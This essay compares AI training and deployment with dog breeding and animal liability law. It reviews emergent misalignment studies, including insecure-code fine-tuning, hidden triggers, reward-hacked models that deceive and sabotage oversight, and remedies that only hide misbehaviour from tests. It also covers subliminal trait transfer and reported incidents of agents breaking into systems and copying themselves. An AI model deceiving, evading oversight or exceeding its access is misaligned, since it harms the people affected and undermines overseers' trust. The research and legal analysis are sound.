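The closest parallel to a correlated response in AI is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. Afterwards the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence or fraud when asked how to make money fast.

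The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports the main results and the controls, which the table summarises.

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code, no warning to the user | Malicious answers about 20% of the time from GPT-4o, against none before |
| Only 500 such examples | Little change |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No misalignment |
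| The same insecure code, which the user had requested for teaching | No misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Misalignment only when the trigger appears |

The teaching control is the most informative because its answers contained the same code and only the request differed. If writing insecure code were directly tied to malice inside the model, the teaching version should have had the same effect. The model seems to have generalised from the whole exchange, in which an assistant quietly gave a trusting user something harmful. A breeder can get a similar result by accident. A dog may bite because he is frightened or because he is guarding, and selecting one kind of biter could have different side effects from selecting the other.

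The evidence that the effect exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The figure of 20 per cent comes from the original set of only eight questions, chosen to give a misaligned model an opportunity to answer harmfully, and another language model judged the answers. It therefore does not measure the general rate of harmful answers.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment with training data other than code. They generated wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one field at a time. Each set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, and the matching correct advice did not. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly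 more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This form of training is the most like breeding, because the grader gives each answer a single score, much as Belyaev's team graded each fox, and never supplies an example of the wanted answer. Rewarding wrong advice in one field also made the model worse in others, which strengthens the comparison with a correlated response.

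In their experiments, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Data written by people, rather than generated for the experiment, caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. The dramatic cases therefore come mostly from training on thousands of uniformly bad answers. A responsible developer is unlikely to do that by mistake, but could more easily reward cheating without noticing.

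### Can developers predict the side effects?

Breeders who know the genetic correlation between two traits can predict how selecting for one will change the other. Researchers have been looking for something similar inside language models, and they disagree about what they have found.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and looked for features that had become more active. In ordinary text, one of these features responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. When the team increased this feature in the original model, the model gave misaligned answers. When they reduced it in the fine-tuned models, the misalignment fell. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing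 misalignment generalization* (2025) concludes that training on wrong answers strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model had already acquired from internet text. In a breeder's terms, this is pleiotropy, because one feature affects many behaviours.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, they scored how malicious the model's answers were. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,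 that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

If this holds up, developers can estimate something like a genetic correlation before training, without first measuring both traits in hundreds of relatives as a breeder must. But the correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well they could predict any single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, grouped them in sets of up to 20 and averaged the scores within each set. If the correlation is between those averages, as their description suggests, it has the same weakness as the figures based on breed averages, and a correlation of 0.7 between averages could correspond to only about 0.2 between single questions. They also reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, though the pattern appeared in many layers.

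Li and colleagues doubt that one persona explains all the cases. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and found that this cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. They also compared how different datasets changed models internally, on the same −1 to 1 scale as a genetic correlation. In one model, the changes from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, at 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04.

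When the team simply instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers were no worse on questions near the training data. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a wholly evil character. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's more modest claim that a shared feature becomes stronger, especially because the two teams used different models.

Models with similar overall misalignment scores can also differ in which behaviours have become worse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, excluded items from the same field as the training data, and compared each model with its state before fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall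 rate on the original eight questions often differed greatly in which behaviours had become worse. The team trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, much as genetic drift can look like a side effect of selection. Similar models trained on harmless answers to the same questions showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the test items are unlikely to have caused the result.

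Researchers describe the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. Developers may therefore be able to tell that a dataset is risky before they can predict what it will do. A breeder who noticed that a strain was turning out badly was in roughly the same position.

### Undoing the damage

Harmful training can be corrected quickly. OpenAI took the GPT-4o model that it had fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 30 training steps on 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0 per cent. A breeder who had spoiled the temperament of a line of dogs would need several generations to restore it, and might not succeed.

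But a score of zero means only that the bad behaviour did not appear on the test. In the trigger experiment, a model behaved normally until a particular signal appeared in the request, so it would have passed any test that lacked the signal. Domingues and colleagues report that remedies generally reduce emergent misalignment without removing it completely, and that some merely hide it, so the treated models pass the standard tests but misbehave in contexts that resemble their training. OpenAI's quick repair might be thorough, but showing that would require searching for contexts where the model still misbehaves.

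### Traits that travel through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, looks even more like inheritance. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

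Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed only between models that shared the same origin, meaning that they had started from the same weights or very similar ones. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose both models start from weights *w*, and fine-tuning moves the teacher to *w* + *d*. On a given prompt their outputs then differ by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher moves the student's weights by:

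η × *J*ᵀ*Jd*

The part of this step that points in the direction *d* is proportional to the square of the length of *Jd*, so it cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different weights, *d* no longer points from the student to the teacher, and the argument fails.

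The calculation covers one small step and a teacher altered by fine-tuning, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size. In practice the change may be small. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced the effect in open models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small added component. The effect was strongest when this component was of intermediate complexity, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

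The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Student models trained with a standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of answers when that instruction was present, but in only about 13 per cent without it. The untreated model mentioned them in about 9 per cent. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and one family of models showed no effect.

This weakens the comparison with inheritance considerably, because a pup doesn't lose its parents' temper when someone changes the wording of a command. A narrower worry remains, because developers do use one model's output to train another, and checking that output for offensive content won't catch a trait that no word in it reveals. Emergent misalignment does not seem to be the same kind of artefact. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments that found it in three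 families of models, with both full fine-tuning and the simplest version of LoRA.

### The flattering update

These experiments were designed to produce bad behaviour, but OpenAI also produced it by accident in a product. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off.

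OpenAI's mistake resembles that of farmers who selected hens by individual egg counts. A rating records whether the user liked an answer, not whether it was good for him. The resulting flattery is a weaker example of a correlated response than the insecure code case, because people like praise and a model rewarded for pleasing them can be expected to give some. The withdrawal also shows that a developer has much more control than a breeder, who cannot recall a temperament from every home at once.

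### Where training and breeding differ

Littermates differ from one another, but every copy of a released model has the same weights. What developers learn about one copy therefore applies to the rest, provided that the surrounding system and settings are the same, and any fault in one copy is in all of them. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million, and users ask it 100 million questions a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. A dog with an equally rare fault may never show it.

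Fine-tuning is faster than breeding, so developers can look for side effects more easily. A round of fine-tuning can take days or less, while a generation of Belyaev's foxes took about a year. Domingues and colleagues' design required about 200 fine-tuned models, including those trained on harmless data for comparison. A dog breeder could not repeat a mating programme 200 times to separate a real side effect from chance. Developers therefore have less excuse for not running such checks. But speed also lets them release a new version before anyone has used the old one for long, and some faults, like aggression in older springers, take time to appear.

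Developers can also inspect and alter a model's weights and internal activity. OpenAI found that its persona feature sometimes signaled misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers, and proposed using such features as an early warning. Altering a model's internals is riskier than inspecting them. Some of the answers OpenAI got by strengthening the feature were incoherent, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that adjusting a model's activity can cause broad misalignment. When Li and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with insecure code from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

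Developers can describe the conduct they want in training data, which breeders cannot do for a line of dogs. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training a model on a small number of specially written documents to make its answers more compassionate towards animals. The effect survived later fine-tuning better than the effect of training on example instructions and answers. Compassion towards humans also appeared to increase, an unplanned but welcome side effect. This suggests that the spread of behaviour seen after training on insecure code can also be beneficial. The teaching control in the original experiment also supports this, since stating a purpose in the request was enough to prevent the harm.

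The limits of this method are not yet clear. A model can describe good conduct accurately and still behave differently, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the method works for traits such as honesty. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues for relying less on prescribed rules and letting experience among people shape how AI agents balance competing aims. It assumes that selection can favour behaviours nobody specified in advance, which makes the approach more like breeding, with the same risk of selecting for the wrong thing.

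A model's abilities can grow far beyond its predecessor's, and this is the difference from breeding that most favours Yudkowsky and Soares. A breeder works with variation that already exists in the animals, and a clever dog is roughly as clever as other dogs, so people know what sort of trouble it can cause. A developer can use more computation and data to produce a model that can do things no earlier version could. Earlier versions may have behaved well because of limits the new model lacks, and the people checking it may find its work harder to judge. Christiano's more hopeful view assumed careful supervision throughout, which is easier to maintain when each generation differs only a little from the last.

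Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models of the GPT-4o family whose main round of training had used between about 0.001% and 100% of GPT-4o's computation. The smallest models gave incoherent answers whatever data they were fine-tuned on, but among the larger ones emergent misalignment generally increased with size. They suggest that larger models generalise more from the same examples. A dog breeder can expect a side effect to be about as strong in the next generation as in the last, but a developer who moves to a larger model may get a stronger one from the same data.

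## Does an AI developer stand where the breeder stands, or the keeper?

A developer that trains a model does much of what a breeder does, and the resulting model has dispositions that nobody wrote into it. Whether the developer is also in the keeper's position depends on how it releases the model.

Many developers run their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. They are both breeder and keeper, because they can see how people use the model and can change it or switch it off. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like a breeder who sells the litter. But a breeder sells perhaps eight pups and can record who bought them, whereas strangers can copy published weights any number of times, and the developer cannot get them back or correct a fault in the copies.

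A business or person who puts a model to use is a keeper. This is clearest with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task with many steps, such as booking a journey, with little supervision. Contract law already tends to support this view. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order placed by an agent binds the business using it if the agent is that business's instrument and stays within its task. Agents become less like instruments as they decide for themselves whether, when and in what order to act.

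Under the Animals Act, a dog can have two keepers at once. By analogy, when a developer runs a model for a business, both the developer and the business can be its keepers.

### One injury, three arrangements

In 1999 Sony began selling AIBO, a robot pet that could learn words and new movements. In *The responsibility gap*, the computer scientist Andreas Matthias (2004) imagined an advanced version that learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asked whether responsibility lay with the manufacturer, the parents who had switched the robot on, or nobody.

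Suppose a trained model controls the robot, and the model's developer rewarded long battery life without checking how the robot moved near toddlers. Nobody chose to make the robot gallop, just as no egg farmer chose to make hens peck. Who could have prevented the injury depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can change the model? | Who can see the robot near children? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells the robot and runs its model remotely | The developer | The parents, and the developer through its records |
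| The developer publishes the weights, and a toy firm puts a copy in its own robot | The toy firm | The parents, and the toy firm if it monitors its robots |
| A hotel rents robots for its lobby, and the developer runs the model | The developer | Hotel staff, and the developer through its records |

In the first arrangement the developer has nearly all the control. If ten families complain about galloping, it can correct every robot overnight, while the parents can only shut the robot in another room. In the second, the developer may never hear of the accident and could only have prevented it before release. The toy firm is a keeper until it sells the robot, and if it fine-tunes the model it also becomes partly a breeder. In the third, the hotel knows when the lobby is full of children and the developer knows how the model makes the robot move, so each has only part of the information needed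 to foresee the injury.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that prepares legal statements on new technology, published its view of how English law handles accidental harm from AI. CMS's *How should the law respond when AI causes harm?* (2026) reports that the taskforce's earlier draft defined AI by its unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and limited control by users. Most dogs are also unpredictable, opaque in their reasoning and only partly under their owners' control.

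According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the UKJT's final statement rejects the idea that an AI system can itself be liable. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for an AI's conduct in the way an employer is for an employee's. Liability without fault exists mainly under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers pay for injuries caused by defective products. The Act typically applies to AI only when the AI is part of a tangible product.

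A robot dog is tangible, so in all three arrangements the child could claim against the robot's producer without proving negligence. He would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is less clear whether he could also claim against a developer that had only published the weights. He would have to prove negligence to win against the hotel.

If a chatbot had instead told his parents the wrong dose of a medicine, the Act would probably not apply at all. Without negligence or a promised result, losses "usually lie where they fall", according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, meaning the injured person bears them. So a victim's chances of compensation in England depend heavily on whether the model has a body, which has little to do with who trained it or who was in charge of it.

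### The responsibility gap

Matthias used the robot and three other machines to argue that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose.

With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. For a candle, common knowledge of how candles behave serves the same purpose. Someone who burns his house down with a candle he is using properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

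A machine that learns during use does not fit this division. The maker cannot describe behaviour that the machine has yet to acquire, and the user cannot predict it. If the machine learns by trial and error, the maker has to allow errors because the machine cannot improve without them. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machines to be responsible for what they do. Society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

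Matthias's argument fits one of his own examples, a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower, better than it fits most current language models. Their weights stay fixed between rounds of training, so a developer can test the same weights that its customers will use. Customers still put the model into situations that the developer never tried, so some of its behaviour remains unpredictable, but the developer is better informed than the lift's maker.

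Matthias also conceded in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers. That moves responsibility from the accident to the decision to sell, which a person controlled. Similarly, a breeder cannot control whether a grown dog bites, but he does choose whether to sell a pup from a snappish line to a family with small children, and whether to tell them about the line's temperament.

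He deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, but animal law separates them, so a victim can be compensated even when no one can be blamed. The Henleys were not careless about their fences, yet they had to pay when their frightened horse hit a car. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a workaround that courts developed for complicated products whose effects are hard to foresee or trace.

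The gap is harder to close in criminal law, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people through online job platforms, so that each worker does one innocent-looking part of a crime. He lists 20 possible outcomes for users, developers, workers and agents. The party is clearly liable in one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party is not liable in nine. The cases are hypothetical and several concern the agent itself, so these counts do not measure how often a real crime would go unpunished.

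Krook also describes the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika that he was an assassin. It replied, "I'm impressed." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Like the breeder of the dog Lennox, the company that made the chatbot was not on trial, and the judge did not focus on its liability.

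### Would a breeder meet the tracing condition?

A different approach is to say in advance what knowledge someone must have before people may use a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, chiefly with weapons in mind. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must:

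- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it;
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink knowing he would drive.

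The first requirement concerns only capabilities and effects, which breeders can know without knowing the mechanisms behind them. A breeder who has followed his pups for years and knows that one in ten snaps at strangers understands what his line can do, even if he knows nothing about its genes. A breeder who never asked how his pups turned out may also meet the requirement, since he could have found out. So ignorance of the mechanism does not by itself excuse either a breeder or a developer.

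Matthias wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this does not rule out errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. A rate does not show that anyone chose a particular error, but someone who knows the rate and goes ahead has chosen the risk. Courts regularly hold people responsible for risks they knowingly took.

A more serious weakness is that knowledge of outcomes may hold only in the conditions where someone observed them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost perfectly by checking for snow in the background. Anyone who knew only its score would have wrongly expected it to recognize a husky photographed in snow. Breeders face this problem less often, because most of their dogs go to homes like those of earlier litters.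 A developer whose customers give a chatbot control of a company's accounts is much more exposed to it. The developer's knowledge of outcomes may meet the tracing condition for the old use but not for the new one.

The condition can also fail when knowledge and responsibility are split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon, so no single person meets both requirements. Breeders and keepers can divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way. The breeder knows that the line is snappish but thinks the buyer is responsible for a sold dog, while the buyer accepts responsibility but thinks the dog is gentle.

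The hotel and the developer are in this position too, and the developer could largely fix it by sharing what it knows with the hotel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft before take-off, and that designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

### Treating machines like animals

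Some researchers have proposed applying animal law directly to machines. In *Liability in Robotics*, Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues (2010) developed an earlier framework for treating robots as animals. They thought the important distinction was between dangerous and safe robots, and used dangerous dogs to illustrate it, with bans or restrictions as possible responses.

Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab has also compared robots with animals, though partly for another purpose. Selinger (2021), in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, recalls her suggestion that the law should give some protection to robots people become attached to. Cruelty laws give animals some protection, but they do not determine who compensates a person hurt by an animal.

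Krook (2026) suggests adapting the Animals Act to AI agents and treating the user as the keeper. A user who knew that an agent was of a dangerous kind and lost control of it would be strictly liable for the harm. His examples of a dangerous kind are an agent with known criminal features, one without safeguards, and an openly published model that nobody has tested by trying to make it misbehave.

Krook doubts that this would work in every case, because an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, and its user would then be unaware of the danger and not liable. The doubt comes partly from merging two separate rules in the Act, under which a keeper's knowledge matters for dogs and horses but not for tigers. Legislators who followed the Act closely could treat some kinds of agent like tigers, so that a user's ignorance would be no defence, and the rest like dogs, but they would have to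 decide which kinds belong in each group.

Treating the user as the keeper suits someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. It is less fair to someone who uses an agent hosted by the developer, because the developer can monitor and stop the agent and the user often can't. The Act's definition would cover both of them, since both have a kind of possession. Its rule about abandoned animals would also be useful, because a user who forgot about a running agent would remain responsible for it.

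Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018) that comparing robots to animals misleads people about liability and moral status. They accept that both can be trained, can help or harm people, and can win their affection. But, according to the University of Bergen's summary of the paper, animals are living things that feel, while robots are machines. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), found some of their criticisms valid and others less so.

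Whether a dog or a robot can feel matters little in deciding who should pay for the harm it causes. The Animals Act compensates victims, and a bitten child's claim doesn't depend on whether the dog can suffer. The fact that robots are machines matters more, because a machine has a maker whose decisions a court can examine. A wild animal has no maker, which is a strong objection to comparing AI with tigers.

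The objection that people make AI models but not animals is weaker when the animals are dogs, since people shaped dogs over many generations. But developers have far more control over a model than breeders have over a pup, and they can keep changing it after release. Animal law puts nearly all the liability on keepers partly because breeders can do so little once they have sold a dog. That reason does not apply to a developer that still runs its model.

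### Are test results knowledge of a dangerous tendency?

Developers test their models before release and often publish what they find. A court that applied the known-tendency rule for tame animals to AI would have to decide whether a bad test result counts as knowledge of a dangerous tendency.

Suppose a developer reports that its agent used passwords nobody had given it in 3 of 1,000 test runs. The developer cannot say which later run will go wrong, but if real use resembles the test, the chance of at least one such run in the next thousand is about 95 per cent. Few dog owners know their animal's habits so exactly, and the old rule never required a keeper to predict when the dog would bite. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses a related approach, in which courts would use a system's operating characteristics as evidence of human fault.

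The known tendency also had to match the harm, so knowing that a dog killed hens was not enough to make its keeper liable when it bit the postman. If tests showed that an AI agent cheated at programming exercises and it later broke into a website, the victim's lawyer could argue that the owner knew it broke rules to reach a goal. The owner's lawyer could reply that nobody had seen it break into a website before. Courts would probably have to decide case by case how similar the two behaviors were.

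Bad behaviour in a test would count against a developer whose customers were likely to create the same circumstances, though developers might object that testers provoke it on purpose. A dog that bites when a tester corners it has still shown that it bites when cornered, and the Animals Act can cover a trait that appears only in particular circumstances.

Under this rule, a developer that tested thoroughly and published everything would become liable because of what it learned, while one that tested nothing could plead ignorance. A court or legislature could avoid this problem by adapting Maryland's presumption about dog owners and presuming that a developer knew whatever a reasonable test would have found.

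Publishing also informs keepers. A hotel that has read about the galloping can no longer claim ignorance. The developer's report then works like Matthias's operating manual, provided a hotel manager can understand it. A 200-page technical document that mentions the gallop once would be a poor reason to move liability from the developer to the hotel.

### Strict liability or liability for defects

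The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed directive on AI liability. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers and businesses but does not settle who compensates a victim, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* points out. Compensation therefore depends more on the revised Product Liability Directive, which Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares with the English position.

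The revised directive treats software as a product, whether or not it comes in a physical object, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Member states have to pass national laws to implement it by the same date. A family in the EU harmed by a chatbot's medical advice could then claim against the chatbot's producer without proving carelessness, which it probably could not do in England. India is closer to England, since nobody has yet interpreted the definition of a product in Indian consumer law to include software, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

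The family would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This could be difficult if the model gives only one dangerous answer in a million. If no developer can do better, a court might decide that people are not entitled to expect better, and that the model is therefore not defective.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. In the second robot arrangement, the toy firm would be liable for its robot, but a developer that published the weights without a commercial purpose would not be.

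Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would put the risk on developers through strict liability. Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable way to allocate responsibility for advanced AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). If a developer were strictly liable for all the harm its model did, the family would not need to show a defect. The developer would pay even if only one answer in a million caused harm, and would have a reason to reduce that rate even if the law already considered the model safe enough.

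If only developers were strictly liable, keepers would have less reason to be careful. The hotel could let the robots move too fast through the lobby at breakfast, knowing that the developer would pay for any harm. A court could prevent this by making the developer and the keeper share the cost, as it could with a breeder and a dog owner.

Strict liability is also less effective when the harm exceeds the developer's wealth. Suppose a firm worth £10 billion takes a one-in-1,000 risk of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is £1 billion, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is £10 million, or 1 per cent of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. A dog cannot cause damage on this scale, although a badly injured child may still be unable to collect from a keeper with no money.

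*Acting with AI* proposes choosing the liability rule according to how the person and the system worked together. If the AI was used as a tool, product liability would apply. If the user handed over the whole job, as one would to an independent contractor, the developer could be liable. If the two planned the harmful act together over a long exchange, the court would look at that exchange. This treats users more fairly than a single rule would, but it requires records of what happened. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no records exist.

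### The Medicare inquiry

Australia's parliament recently dealt with a case in which the developer was clearly both breeder and keeper. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and obtained non-public statistics. OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time, and no customer was using it. The company said the model had been searching for answers and had not reached any personal health records.

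According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened, by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public later that month.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon said staff had waited because they wanted to understand more of the facts. He also said they had seen the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government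 hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI had trained the model and set and run the test, so nobody at the hearing had to argue about which company was responsible. OpenAI's apology to the committee does not establish legal liability, however. The government is reviewing whether the breach violated Australian law and is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

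Under a known-tendency rule, the date of the breach would matter. It happened before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't know its agents did such things, unless earlier tests had shown it. OpenAI can no longer argue this for new breaches. Information Age reports that the company has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Kwon said that new real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. If that breach was new, OpenAI already knew of the tendency when it happened.

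Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Victims who don't know whose agent did the damage cannot claim against anybody, however good the liability rules are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults other firms' systems. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because something in the group has used a defence contractor's network. One outside service reportedly only relayed data from its users, the main systems report that they stayed within his settings, and some of the agents no longer exist.

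Arbel and colleagues would require the law to tie every action by an AI agent to an identifiable person. They propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and people would own, with a digital certificate for everything it did. England already has a simpler version for dogs, a microchip that identifies the keeper. The chip works only if the keeper has registered the dog and someone catches it. An AI agent running on downloaded weights would be at least as easy to leave unregistered.

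## Can testing the individual replace judging by the class?

Critics of breed bans usually want the law to judge each dog by its own behaviour. That is simple enough once a dog has bitten someone, but to act before a bite, officials need a test that can tell dangerous dogs from safe ones. In 2004 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that breed alone cannot establish whether a dog is dangerous, but it let lawmakers keep using breed for the time being because there was no reliable scientific method of finding out. The court told them to keep up with the research. A good enough test would remove much of the court's reason for tolerating breed rules.

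### What happens in a temperament test

An assessor puts the dog in a series of staged situations and records how it reacts. In animal shelters, according to Sueda's *Validity of Behavior Evaluations for Shelter Dogs*, the assessor typically pets and restrains the dog, brings it near another dog and takes away a toy. Some assessors use an artificial hand to interfere with its food, or a doll to stand in for a child. Berlin's official form, the *Bewertungsbogen für den Wesenstest*, includes playing with, luring, frustrating and threatening the dog, and having it meet a "drunk" person.

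In Berlin the assessor then describes each of these reactions and judges it appropriate or inappropriate, giving reasons. Other tests use a numbered scale, such as the one in Martin Rütter's *Beurteilung des Hundes in verschiedenen Situationen* (2025), a form from a German dog school. A dog that threatens while standing still or backing away scores 3. If it comes part of the way it scores 4, and the assessor notes whether it stopped by itself or the lead stopped it. A bite or attack scores 5 if the dog growls, barks or bares its teeth, and 6 if it gives no warning, since people can back away from a growl. The top score of 7 is for a dog that attacks without warning and takes more than ten minutes to calm down.

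Shelters differ widely in how much aggression a dog can show and still pass a behaviour test. Patronek and Bradley (2016), in *No better than flipping a coin*, describe thresholds for failing that range from a single growl to several bites on a fake hand or doll. In an online survey they cite, about a quarter of the organisations, mostly small private ones, used a formal test, and 60 per cent of those had designed their own. A dog could therefore fail at one shelter and pass at another with the same behaviour.

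### Lower Saxony and Washington State

Lower Saxony once restricted listed breeds, and Animal Farm Foundation says a comparison of those breeds with golden retrievers helped end the list. Under the state's *Niedersächsisches Gesetz über das Halten von Hunden* (2011), as it stood in 2020, officials must investigate any report that a dog is unusually aggressive, for instance because it has bitten a person or another animal. If they find facts that justify the suspicion, they declare the dog dangerous. Its keeper must then leash and muzzle it outside escape-proof property, and must either apply for a permit or give it up. To get the permit, the keeper must pass a practical exam with the dog, and the dog must pass a temperament test.

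Only vets with special experience in behavioural therapy may run the test. They follow the state agriculture ministry's protocol, *Wesenstest für Hunde* (2003). According to *Niedersächsisches Hundegesetz* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2020), a government answer to a state parliamentary question, the vet first takes the dog's history and examines it for illness that might affect its behaviour. The vet then tests how the dog learns and handles frustration, before exposing it to sights, sounds and smells involving people, dogs, other animals and objects. The dog should be at least 15 months old and unfamiliar with the test site. If the result is unclear, the vet tests the dog again on its own territory. The owner's behaviour also counts towards the assessment.

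A dog that passes the test is still officially classed as dangerous, but its keeper can get a permit that normally ends the muzzle requirement. The dog must stay on a lead unless officials lift that requirement too. Officials can also attach conditions, such as a muzzle around children, training for the dog or a better fence. From 2011 to August 2020 the state's local authorities declared 2,065 dogs dangerous and lifted only 30 of those findings. The low number doesn't show whether the test is accurate, because under the state's administrative law officials cannot withdraw a finding that was lawful when they made it.

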